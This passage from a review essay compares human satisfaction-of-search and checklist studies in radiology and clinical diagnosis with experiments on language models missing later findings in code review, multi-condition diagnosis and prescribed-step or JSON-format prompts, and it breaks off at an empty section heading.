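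The severe fractures in that study mostly appeared on CT scans and the subtle ones on ordinary radiographs, so the change of image type might have protected readers from missing the subtle ones. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012) therefore showed 24 participants major injuries on radiographs in *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, and again found no effect. A severe injury may warn readers that the accident was violent and that other bones are probably broken. If so, the effect of a first finding depends on what it leads the reader to expect, and a serious bug in a file could make a reviewer either more or less careful.

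### Seeing an abnormality without reporting it

The more recent chest studies point to the third explanation. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule did not significantly change ROC accuracy (p = 0.93) or inspection time (p = 0.58). But when it was present, the radiologists reported fewer native abnormalities and also made fewer false reports. They could still tell abnormal from normal images equally well, but they wanted more certainty before reporting anything else.

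The researchers also reanalysed their film studies from 1990 and 2000 and found the same reluctance and a real loss of accuracy. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, repeated the 2015 experiment with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. The table gives the midpoint of each range of rates.

| Experiments | Native abnormalities reported, without → with nodule | False reports, without → with nodule |
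|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | 52% → 45% | 18.5% → 15% |
| Digital, 2015 | 35% → 29% | 11.5% → 7.5% |
| Digital, tired readers, 2017 | 39% → 33% | 10% → 5% |

A standard index of how well someone separates two kinds of case makes the 2017 result easier to interpret:

d′ = z(correct report rate) − z(false report rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the tired readers, d′ is 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it. This check is rough because the inputs are midpoints, but it gives no sign that the readers were worse at telling abnormal from normal images when the nodule was present. If the nodule had only made abnormalities harder to recognise, correct reports would have fallen without a matching fall in false reports.

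The unchanged inspection time in 2015 is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in the CT experiments, readers may have spent time on the nodule and less on everything else. But a shorter search would normally lower ROC accuracy too, so reluctance remains the better explanation of that study's results. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the effect changed between the film and digital studies, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

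Each cause needs a different remedy. If readers stop early, a required second pass should help. A radiologist proposed a systematic viewing order in 1962, and the idea later led to trials of checklists. If the first finding occupies memory, it would be better to hide that finding and start again. Neither remedy helps much when a reader has already seen the second abnormality and decided not to mention it. That reader needs permission to report doubtful findings, which also leads to more false reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are abnormal, and a new instruction returns the tired readers to the reporting rates they had when no nodule was present. They would report 6 more real abnormalities and make 45 more false reports.

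Helping readers detect the first finding may not help them detect the second. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell tested software prompts that marked the nodule. Even prompts that were always right did not counteract satisfaction of search, and readers set stricter thresholds for reporting than in earlier studies, possibly because they searched less.

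### Falling recall in files with many flaws

In the best-known result that resembles satisfaction of search in language models, described earlier, Pushkar and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's recall on C files fell from 94% with one planted flaw to 46% with nine. They describe the models as "giving up" after finding a few. That claim is easier to check using the average number of flaws each model found, which is recall multiplied by the number of flaws planted.

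| Model and language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, C | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, C | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Python | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Llama found more flaws whenever there were more to find, so it did not stop at the first one. Qwen2.5-32B came closer to satisfaction of search, finding barely more than one flaw per file even when there were nine.

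A bias towards short lists would produce the same falling curve. A model that recognised all nine flaws but tended to list only about four would have a recall of about 44%. Some models seem to have trouble with quantity even when they don't have to search for anything. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters undercount the items in plain text lists.

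Asking for longer lists does not reliably stop models from missing later findings. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models pad their lists when the output format sets a minimum number of entries. A developer who required at least five bugs per file could therefore get five entries from a model that searched no better than before.

The files with more flaws may also have been harder to review, or may not have contained all the flaws they were meant to. Pushkar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each file to include every requested flaw, subtly and without breaking the code, but they don't describe checking that it did. If it planted only half of the nine flaws, a perfect reviewer would score about 50%. The same model found only 15% of the flaws in the nine-flaw C files when it acted as a reviewer, which is some reason to doubt that it could plant them all.

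The added-nodule design would remove this problem. Researchers would leave one flaw unchanged, add others elsewhere in the file, and score only the original. If the model then detected the original less often, missing or subtler flaws could not explain the drop. Researchers would still have to rule out a bias towards short lists, for example by asking the model directly about the original flaw after the review.

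In Python, recall for four of the five models fell between one flaw and three, then rose at five and again at nine. Llama's recall, for example, was 51% with one flaw, 40% with three, 51% with five and 59% with nine. Neither satisfaction of search nor a fixed preference for short lists predicts this recovery. The fifth model, Mistral, has Python rows that match its C rows to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error, so its Python results aren't usable evidence.

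There are other reasons for caution. The abstract reports recall below 30% on complex Python files, but the lowest Python figure in the tables is 31%. In files with three or more flaws, the models almost never named a flaw type that the researchers hadn't planted. This is surprising because the files were real code from GitHub and probably had flaws of their own. The paper warns that finding those would count as an error.

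A model may also have low recall because it finds real problems that aren't on the scorer's list. On *PROBE*, the best of ten current models recovered 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, yet a panel of language-model judges confirmed most of the models' findings as real bugs. The models disproportionately found local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the public interface. The date bug in the shop file is a wrong comparison, so a model might report it and miss a different sort of bug whether or not the two appeared together.

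### Second diagnoses in current models

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) is a medical benchmark that uses artificial patients with one to four conditions each. Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, either received the full record or interviewed a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Their instructions were to give every diagnosis that the evidence supported. No model found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews.

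In one of the two sources of cases, GPT-5.6 with the full record found the exact set of conditions for 30% of patients with one condition, 10% with two, 4% with three and none with four. The score requires a complete set, so it would fall as the number of conditions rose even if finding one had no effect on finding the others. As in a chain of steps without repair, a model that gets each condition right with probability q, regardless of the others, gets all k right with probability q^k. With q = 0.30, the formula gives 9%, 3% and 1% for two, three and four conditions, which is close to what GPT-5.6 scored. These figures therefore give no evidence that finding one condition made GPT-5.6 miss another.

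Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, scored well below the formula's predictions. It found the exact set for 76% of patients with one condition, so the formula predicts 58%, 44% and 33%, but the model scored 23%, 4% and 0%. Overlapping symptoms may explain part of this gap, because they make a combined case harder to untangle. However, the records contained enough information for a simple statistical model to recover 79% to 99% of the sets.

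In further experiments on how GPT-5.6 misses the second diagnosis, Kesmen and colleagues compared its questions with those of a decision tree, which always chose the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the set of conditions. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but gained less information from them. It favoured the diagnosis that the opening findings suggested, kept asking about it, and recovered a second condition mainly when a finding it had already seen pointed to that condition. This behaviour is closer to the priming explanation than to early stopping, and it overlaps with anchoring.

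Two simple remedies helped little. Telling models the true number of conditions did not close the gap, so a preference for short lists can't be the whole explanation. Making them continue the interview added mostly wrong diagnoses. People who searched longer for faces in forests tended to detect them better, but longer searching seems less useful to a model that spends the extra time on the same hypothesis.

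### Findings that a narrow request leaves out

Models can also omit a finding that they are able to report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of them mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

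Shin's experiment measures the effect of a narrow request, not of a first finding, because the nodule was present under every instruction. It therefore doesn't test satisfaction of search in the strict sense. A model that obeyed the last instruction also had to leave out other findings. But the ordinary request for a work-up did not forbid them, and the models still omitted dangers that they could report. The models resemble the readers who saw an abnormality and didn't report it more than those who stopped looking, although an omission doesn't show whether a model considered the danger before answering.

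Asking for "the most likely fault", as in the shop example, could have the same effect whatever the order of the steps. In a test on 24 scenarios, Shin found that a separate critic with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. For the shop file, the equivalent would be to send the code in a second call and ask what else is wrong with it.

### Counting letters and auditing code

A visual task provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency to miss later targets. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to count the black Ts in images that had one to four of them scattered among black Ls, with 8 to 32 letters in all. Across 300 images, Claude gave the exact number 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. Neither tended to undercount, and their errors did not shift towards undercounting as the number of Ts increased.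 Both used more reasoning when there were more Ts or more letters, and GPT-5.5 used over a thousand tokens (fragments of text) on the most crowded images.

Wick contrasts this with people, who would be expected to miss later targets, but collected no human data on these images. Many experiments on people also pair an obvious target with a faint one and measure how often people miss the faint one, whereas Wick's Ts were all equally dark.

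Counting letters also differs from auditing code in more important ways. All Ts have the same basic shape, so finding one helps a model recognise the next. Finding a wrong date comparison doesn't help a reviewer recognise an unclosed connection, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which other faults to look for. A model also has little reason to hesitate over reporting a letter, because each shape is either a T or an L, whereas a code reviewer has to decide whether an oddity is worth reporting. To count correctly, a model has to go through the whole image, but it can stop a code review after one good finding and still produce a report that looks complete.

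Neither Wick nor Pushkar and colleagues varied the scaffold, so their studies can't show whether a fixed sequence of steps makes a model miss more findings. In an experiment that did, the model's reasoning could help explain a miss. If the reasoning mentions the open connection but the final report doesn't, the model found the bug and left it out. If neither mentions the connection, the model may not have looked far enough, or may have read the line without recognising the bug.

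## Imposed checklists and fixed viewing orders tested on people

An obvious remedy for missed findings is to have readers check each part of an image in turn, using a list. Radiology textbooks have long recommended similar procedures, and several research groups have tested them. In these experiments, people followed a list or sequence written by someone else, and the researchers knew what each image contained. The results are the closest human evidence on the effects of mandated procedures.

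### A checklist for chest radiographs

An unexpected result led to the best-known test. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 readers said aloud what they were looking at as they searched 58 chest radiographs, with and without an added nodule. In earlier experiments, the nodule had reduced accuracy on the patient's other abnormalities. This time the ROC area did not fall, although a small effect remained when the researchers counted abnormalities that readers found in one condition and missed in the other. The researchers suspected that each reader had made up an informal checklist to have something to say.

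Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, therefore replaced the talking with a formal checklist. Twenty radiologists who were new to these experiments read 57 radiographs from the same set, again with and without a nodule. The checklist began with an overall impression of the image and then moved to the lungs, according to *A checklist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Its order followed the most common search patterns of the readers who had talked.

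For readers with the checklist, adding the nodule did not reduce the ROC area, so by this measure there was no satisfaction-of-search effect. But their area averaged only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked. This means that, given one abnormal and one normal image at random, readers with the checklist would rate the abnormal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with about 75% for those who had talked.

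Both results can be true because the effect is only the difference between accuracy with and without the nodule. A reader who scores 0.75 in both conditions shows no effect, and neither does a reader who scores 0.68 in both. Missing a broken rib both with and without the nodule lowers a reader's overall accuracy but doesn't change the difference.

Press coverage nevertheless gave the impression that the checklist had failed to stop satisfaction of search (SOS). AuntMinnie reported "no SOS reduction" in the ROC area, meaning that the nodule did not lower the area, but readers could easily think the checklist did not reduce the effect. The article also quotes the researchers as saying that a checklist "fails to prevent the SOS effect", which is hard to reconcile with their abstract. They may have meant a subgroup, since the radiologists who said they would use a checklist showed a larger effect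 than the others.

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.75 is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The scores come from separate experiments with different radiologists, who were not randomly assigned to the two methods. The checklist group may have been less skilled. Also, neither group read the images in the ordinary way. If radiologists reading normally would also have scored 0.68, talking helped and the checklist did no harm.

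Berbaum and colleagues suggest that talking fit each reader's own search strategy, whereas the imposed checklist disrupted it. This resembles the contrast between free-form reasoning and a mandated scaffold, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result. The questionnaire gives this explanation mixed support. Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming, but the half who would consider using one had a lower ROC area (0.64) than the half who wouldn't (0.71). If disruption caused the loss, the readers who disliked the checklist might have been expected to do worst.

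A more mundane explanation is that the radiologists had to look away from the image to use the list. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016) used a spoken checklist to avoid this problem. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest radiographs with and without a nodule. When the nodule was present, they were much more reluctant to report anything else, as radiologists had been in Berbaum and colleagues' 2015 experiment without a checklist.

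A list of places to look doesn't change how certain a reader wants to be before reporting a finding. The same reluctance to report could have gone unnoticed in 2006, because it doesn't necessarily lower the area under the ROC curve.

### Training students to look in a fixed order

Textbooks argue that a fixed viewing order should make readers cover the whole image, and that covering the whole image should reveal more abnormalities. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested both claims with eye tracking in *Systematic viewing in radiology*.

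They divided each image into 49 squares and recorded the order in which a person first looked at them. To compare two images, they counted the squares they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

order distance = changes needed ÷ length of the longer sequence

For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-B-D-C takes two replacements, a distance of 0.5. A person who looked at every image in the same order would score 0.

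On five normal radiographs, the average distance was 0.85 for nine radiologists and 0.89 for 11 students. The radiologists were significantly more consistent, but 0.85 is still far from a fixed order. They also looked at less of the image (50% of the squares, against 63%) and took less than half the time. They still correctly called 91% of the images normal, compared with 75% for the students, although the differences in accuracy fell just short of significance.

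In a second experiment, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to three training groups. One group learned to inspect images in a fixed order, from the windpipe to the soft tissues and bones. Another learned to cover the full image by mentally dividing it into nine blocks and inspecting each one. The third was told to look at whatever attracted their attention. All the students then searched 22 radiographs containing 54 abnormalities.

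| Training | Image covered | Order distance | Abnormalities found | Time per image | Time to first look at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow attention | 60% | 0.89 | 47% | 47 s | 6.7 s |
| Fixed order | 65% | 0.87 | 45% | 60 s | 12.0 s |
| Full coverage | 67% | 0.89 | 39% | 51 s | 10.6 s |

Students trained in the fixed order found about as many abnormalities as those who followed their attention. The full-coverage group found significantly fewer, about 21 of the 54 compared with 25. That group's training prescribed no order, so a fixed order can't explain the lower count. Kok and colleagues suggest that dividing the image by position rather than by anatomy distracted the students from the task. A comparable instruction for code would be to inspect every block of fifty lines, even where a block splits a function.

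Training in the fixed order barely changed what the students did. It lowered their order distance only from 0.89 to 0.87, and students tended to abandon the order when an abnormality was obvious. A language model that completes every step as instructed would follow the procedure much more closely, so the fixed-order result doesn't show how large the effect on such a model would be.

*Teaching Systematic Viewing to Final-Year Medical Students Improves Systematicity but Not Coverage* (Van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for 60 students who were more advanced. Each read ten radiographs before training and ten afterwards. Training in a fixed order made their viewing more consistent but gave no advantage in coverage, and detection improved about equally with either kind of training. Van Geel and colleagues recommend spending less teaching time on viewing order and more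 on what diseases look like.

In Kok and colleagues' experiments, students who looked at more of the image did not find significantly more abnormalities, so the results also failed to support the second stage of the textbook argument, that coverage leads to detection. The eye-tracking work on added nodules showed that people can look directly at an abnormality without recognising it. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes another study in which trained students inspected more of the image than untrained students but interpreted it no better.

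*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research on lung nodules, however, found a strong association between coverage and correct detections. Coverage may matter more for targets that a reader can see only by looking almost directly at them. The review gives the useful field of view as 5 degrees on chest radiographs and 2.7 degrees on CT scans, so a reader who skips a region is less likely to notice a nodule there with peripheral vision on CT than on a radiograph.

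### Answering for every item

A checklist can make people consider particular items without fixing the order in which they look. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students in the Detection*, gave 20 of 40 medical students a checklist of anatomical areas, with common pitfalls and frequently missed diagnoses for each. On 13 radiographs with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found an average of 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for those without it. The checklist made no significant difference on the three images with one abnormality or on the two normal images, but with so few images, the study could have detected only a large effect.

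The researchers did not record how the students used the list, so some may have searched in its order while others read it only at the end. The benefit could have come from being reminded of specific diagnoses. In that case, the list succeeded as a coverage list, and the value of its order is unknown.

Psychologists have tested compulsory answers more directly in a laboratory task. Volunteers memorised three pictures of particular objects and the names of three categories, such as animals or hats, then searched displays of up to 12 objects for any of these targets. The categories stood in for unexpected findings, which a radiologist should report but isn't mainly looking for. Volunteers missed about 30% of the category items, and occasional reminders of the categories did not help.

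The psychologists then split the task into two required steps. For each display, volunteers first said whether any of the particular objects were present, then whether anything from the categories was present. They still missed 35% of the category items. They answered the category question after about one second, so most of them had apparently done little further searching.

Misses fell to about 18% when volunteers had to click yes or no for each of the six targets before they could continue. They averaged 8.5 seconds per display, compared with roughly three in the two-question version, partly because they had to click at least seven times. The checklist may not explain the whole drop in misses, because targets also appeared on 70% of displays instead of half, and people generally miss fewer targets when they are common. The checklist didn't eliminate satisfaction of search. Volunteers missed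 1.3% of particular objects that appeared alone and 4.5% when there were two in the display.

The two-question version and the six-answer version both had a fixed order, so the order doesn't explain why only the six-answer version worked. The difference was that volunteers had to answer separately for each target. In the shop example, "does the code close every connection it opens?" is that kind of question, whereas "look for anything else" resembles the second question in the two-question version, which volunteers hurried through. The length of the list limits this approach, since a radiologist could not give a separate answer for everything that can go wrong in a chest.

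### Findings the list names and findings it leaves out

A narrow instruction increased misses much more in *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021). Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules on a series of CT scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. When questioned afterwards, 33 did not report the mass and 15 did not report the swollen nodes. Of 30 other radiologists who viewed the same scan and were asked which abnormalities it showed, one missed the mass and three missed the nodes.

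In the second task, which Williams and colleagues describe as a search for a broader range of abnormalities, the radiologists answered by ticking options that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. The 3% miss rate therefore shows how well radiologists do when a list names the finding. They might have missed more if they had been asked to report anything abnormal, with no options.

Unlike the first group, the second also worked online, saw only two scans and didn't have to mark individual nodules. Both miss rates depend on a single scan. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a gap between 66% and 3%. Naming the abnormalities didn't lead people to report them falsely on the normal scan.

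More experienced radiologists were no better at noticing the mass. Those who missed it had searched 44% of the image on average, compared with 49% for those who noticed it, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction seems to have affected what they recognised more than where they looked. Shin's language models, described earlier, also omitted dangers when asked only about the nodule, although they may have recognised them.

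A general heading on a list may not be enough to prevent such misses. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of scans showing brain tumours, compared a reporting template with ordinary free-text reports. The template led to more complete reports. But the expert reader who used it missed a tumour on a nerve, an aneurysm and a small stroke, even though the template covered tumours, blood vessels and the signal that reveals fresh strokes. The free-text reports more clearly described each tumour's texture, which the template did not explicitly cover.

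Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses and a warning that it might not contain the correct one. The list included the correct diagnosis for half of their cases. Another group was told only to write down and rank the diagnoses they were considering.

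| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list or instruction | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The benefit of a complete list was large, while the apparent harm from an incomplete one was small and could have been chance. Taking the averages at face value, the value of a list depends on c, the share of patients whose diagnosis it contains:

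accuracy with the list = 0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

This equals the 49% for students without a list when c is about 0.19. Even a list that contained the answer for one patient in four would give 51%. However, any harm would fall only on patients with unlisted diseases, and mistakes with these patients may also be harder to notice. Students with an incomplete list were significantly more confident than students without one, but no more accurate.

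The lists had no significant effect on how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. They seem to have worked by suggesting diagnoses, not by making students gather more evidence. Someone can consider more possibilities and still close prematurely, before the decisive test.

In Kok, Abed and Robben's trial, seven of the 20 students who used the checklist considered it incomplete and said that gaps could mislead a reader. An item such as "rib fractures" might make someone forget other rib diseases. Similarly, a developer who gives a model a list of common bugs risks making it overlook uncommon ones.

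### Instructions to avoid bias

Some checklists tell clinicians how to think, without naming any findings. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review, gives the example of TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. TWED prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, look for alternatives and ask whether they have enough evidence. The review presents checklists as a way to prevent premature closure, but trials of general advice about bias have been less encouraging.

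*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial with volunteer medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America, using written cases designed to induce bias. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government patient-safety site, the participants believed that the tool worked, but it did not improve their accuracy. A developer who judges a debiasing instruction by the user's impression could likewise conclude that it helped when it did not.

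*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared a checklist of advice about bias with a checklist of medical knowledge reminders. Forty first-year residents and 21 experienced cardiology fellows interpreted ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Neither checklist reduced errors overall, though they may have helped the novices. The debiasing checklist did not help even in cases where the researchers had planted misleading cues.

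Other results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Sherbino in which debiasing training did not reduce medical students' errors. It also describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which such training helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children. The trial used cases designed to test for specific errors. Training may work better when it targets the mistakes people make on one particular diagnosis.

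Kämmer and colleagues' instruction to write down alternatives was similarly general, and it raised accuracy by four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Such an instruction helps only if the person can think of the correct diagnosis. Students given it listed the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 89% when it was on the list they received.

### Searching with a list and checking with one

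In several of the more successful checklist trials, people made a diagnosis first and then checked it. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* reports that this reduced errors in reading ECGs and in diagnosing heart valve disease by physical examination. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of trials from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that cardiology fellows averaged 0.39 errors with an ECG checklist and 1.04 without it. It also reports that residents who examined the heart improved from 46% to 51% correct, but that the checklist helped only if they could gather more information while using it.

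Doctors who missed a murmur in the original examination can catch it by listening to the heart again, but not by checking their notes. A mandated AI pipeline that gives the checking step only an earlier summary is like the version that didn't help the residents.

Committing to a first diagnosis doesn't necessarily prevent people from correcting it. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013), nine kidney specialists and six trainees read the opening features of ten cases and gave an initial diagnosis for each. They then analysed the rest of the case and gave a final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% for the specialists and from 40.0% to 70.0% for the trainees, which means many participants changed a wrong initial answer. The additional data could explain much of this gain, and the study had no group that postponed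 its first diagnosis, so some anchoring may have remained.

The evidence is mixed on whether imposed lists help novices, who have no search strategy of their own, and hinder experts, who do. With the chest checklists, students found more and radiologists appeared to do worse. The ECG trials fit this pattern less well. Cardiology fellows benefited in 2013, and *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* reports that the relative benefit was similar at every level of expertise. But *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, a 2026 study, found no significant benefit for primary care paediatricians reading ECGs, which suggests that a short list can't make up for missing specialist knowledge.

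These results may depend more on when people used the list than on how experienced they were. The radiologists in 2006 had to search by the list, while the cardiology fellows used theirs to review a conclusion. Kok and colleagues similarly recommend teaching students to check their diagnoses systematically instead of searching systematically. However, the trials also differed in their tasks, their lists and their participants' prior knowledge. A direct test would give one group of experts the same list, and have some use it to search and others use it only after searching in their own way.

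## Prescribed steps tested on language models

Radiologists who had to search with a checklist scored lower than radiologists who described their own search aloud, but the two groups were different people in different experiments. Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change the required order of steps and keep everything else the same.

Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of prescribing the order of steps. A prompt that prescribes steps is usually longer than one that doesn't, and it often adds worked examples or a new output format, any of which can change accuracy. In the emergency triage experiment, which came closest to isolating the effect, prompts with four prescribed steps scored about the same on average as free-form reasoning. Other comparisons suggest ways prescribed steps might help or harm, but most change too much at once to measure the effect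 of order.

### Structured prompts for clinical cases

Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that strict step-by-step prompting can constrain a model too much. Their structured prompts made ChatGPT-4o better at choosing diagnostic tests but worse at listing possible diagnoses. The prompts also raised scores for choosing tests by 17.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini became markedly worse at listing diagnoses and Llama became markedly worse at recommending treatment.

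ChatGPT-4o's lower score for diagnoses means that it selected a smaller share of the correct options, which resembles what the missed-finding claim predicts. The cause is less clear, since the method's vote over reshuffled options could have dropped a correct diagnosis that appeared in only a few answers. Chai and Zomorrodi suspect that the longer prompts distracted the models from the case details.

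Gemini became better at choosing tests when the researchers picked worked examples that resembled the case, but not when they picked examples at random and kept the rest of the method the same. About 30% of the 36 cases served as examples, which left only about 25 for testing.

More basically, the study is weak evidence about the order of steps because a model wrote the reasoning in the examples, so no developer had prescribed a sequence. Errors also couldn't spread from one task to the next, because the researchers supplied the correct answers to all earlier tasks. They also switched off Gemini's thinking to match the other two models, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning models.

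### Answering before reasoning

Order has a more obvious effect when a model has to answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo's ten-line prompt told the model to work through the situation, task, action and result (STAR). The model answered correctly in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a follow-up.

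Jo then put the same four steps inside an interview-coaching tool's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which can push a model to state its conclusion first. In a separate informal test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

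The scored runs fit this explanation less well. If the model's only problem had been committing too early, the four steps should still have led it to mention that the car must be there, as they did in the informal test. But it mentioned this in none of the 20 runs with the first profile and in seven of the 20 with the second. The tool's prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which may have left too little room for the steps.

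The two prompts differed in length, role and content as well as in order, and Jo tested only one question. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the model might have answered correctly anyway, but adding the template raised the older Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 85%. Extended thinking was off in the tests of Sonnet 4.6. A model that reasons privately first could work out that the car has to be there, and then write its short answer.

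Required output formats can cause the same problem. Many developers ask for answers in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats reduced reasoning performance by 10 to 30%. According to Jo, this was partly because a model might have to fill in an answer field before it had finished reasoning. The models Tam's team tested are now old, and newer work separates several possible causes.

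*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared increasingly strict requirements on hard mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Required output | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | 60% | 56% |
| Valid JSON with any fields | 51% | 51% |
| Detailed JSON template in the prompt | 34% | 40% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the drop from 60% to 51% could be chance, but the drop to 34% was clearly significant. The detailed template took up 1,774 characters of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote about twice as much text with this template as with plain JSON, so the loss of accuracy didn't come from writing less. When it could solve the problem freely and then convert the solution, it regained 87% of the lost accuracy. Under the strictest requirement, models could reply only by filling in the inputs of a software function, and in practice they wrote no reasoning first.

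*Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines software that enforces a format by blocking invalid text. If the prompt already asks for that format, blocking removes only answers that would have been invalid anyway, so it shouldn't reduce accuracy. In the paper's tests, models given the same prompt and format did better with enforcement than without it. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than free-form reasoning. Lee and colleagues similarly traced most of the accuracy loss to the prompt's request for a format. The harm seems to come much more from making a model reason within a template than from making its final answer fit one.

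Rigid templates probably harm small models most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write down partial results as it works, and that a rigid template forces it to fit these notes into field names and quotation marks. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format, which an automatic format check would accept. Current flagship models reason before they fill in a template, so they probably lose little accuracy on problems of this kind. These results concern the format as a whole, though, and don't show what would happen if a developer changed only the order of the fields.

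### Many attempts with the same template

Prescribed steps may also make separate attempts at a problem too similar. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes this happening on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Land's system used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. A judging model then compared the attempts and chose two answers. In February 2026, the system had the highest verified score on the benchmark, at 72.9%.

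During development, Land tried prompting the models to identify the objects in a grid, then describe the transformation, then apply it. The more prescriptive the prompt, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. Attempts that followed the same template tended to converge on the same answer, even when it was wrong. Splitting the work into separate calls also failed, because the handover between calls caused confusion. In the final prompt, Land asks for an explanation but prescribes no steps.

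Land gives no scores for any of these comparisons. New models came out during the several months of development, and a full run of the final system cost about $2,400. Land says several controlled comparisons were too expensive to run, including one between independent attempts and a sequence of refinements. The claim about templates is therefore a developer's informal observation, though it comes from extensive testing.

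Convergence can harm such a system even if no single attempt gets worse. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 29 succeeds is

1 − 0.9^29 = 95%

If a template makes all 29 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10%. A developer who tested single attempts would see 10% accuracy with or without the template and conclude that it did no harm.

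Land measured the value of unusual answers. Of 167 public test items, the system solved seven because the judging model picked a correct answer that a simple vote would have rejected. Unusual findings could be just as valuable in code review. The study of bug-finding agents showed that repeated runs of the same model can find bugs that one run misses. If a fixed procedure made the runs more alike, repeating it would uncover fewer extra bugs, even if each run found as many as before.

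### Comparison groups that reason anyway

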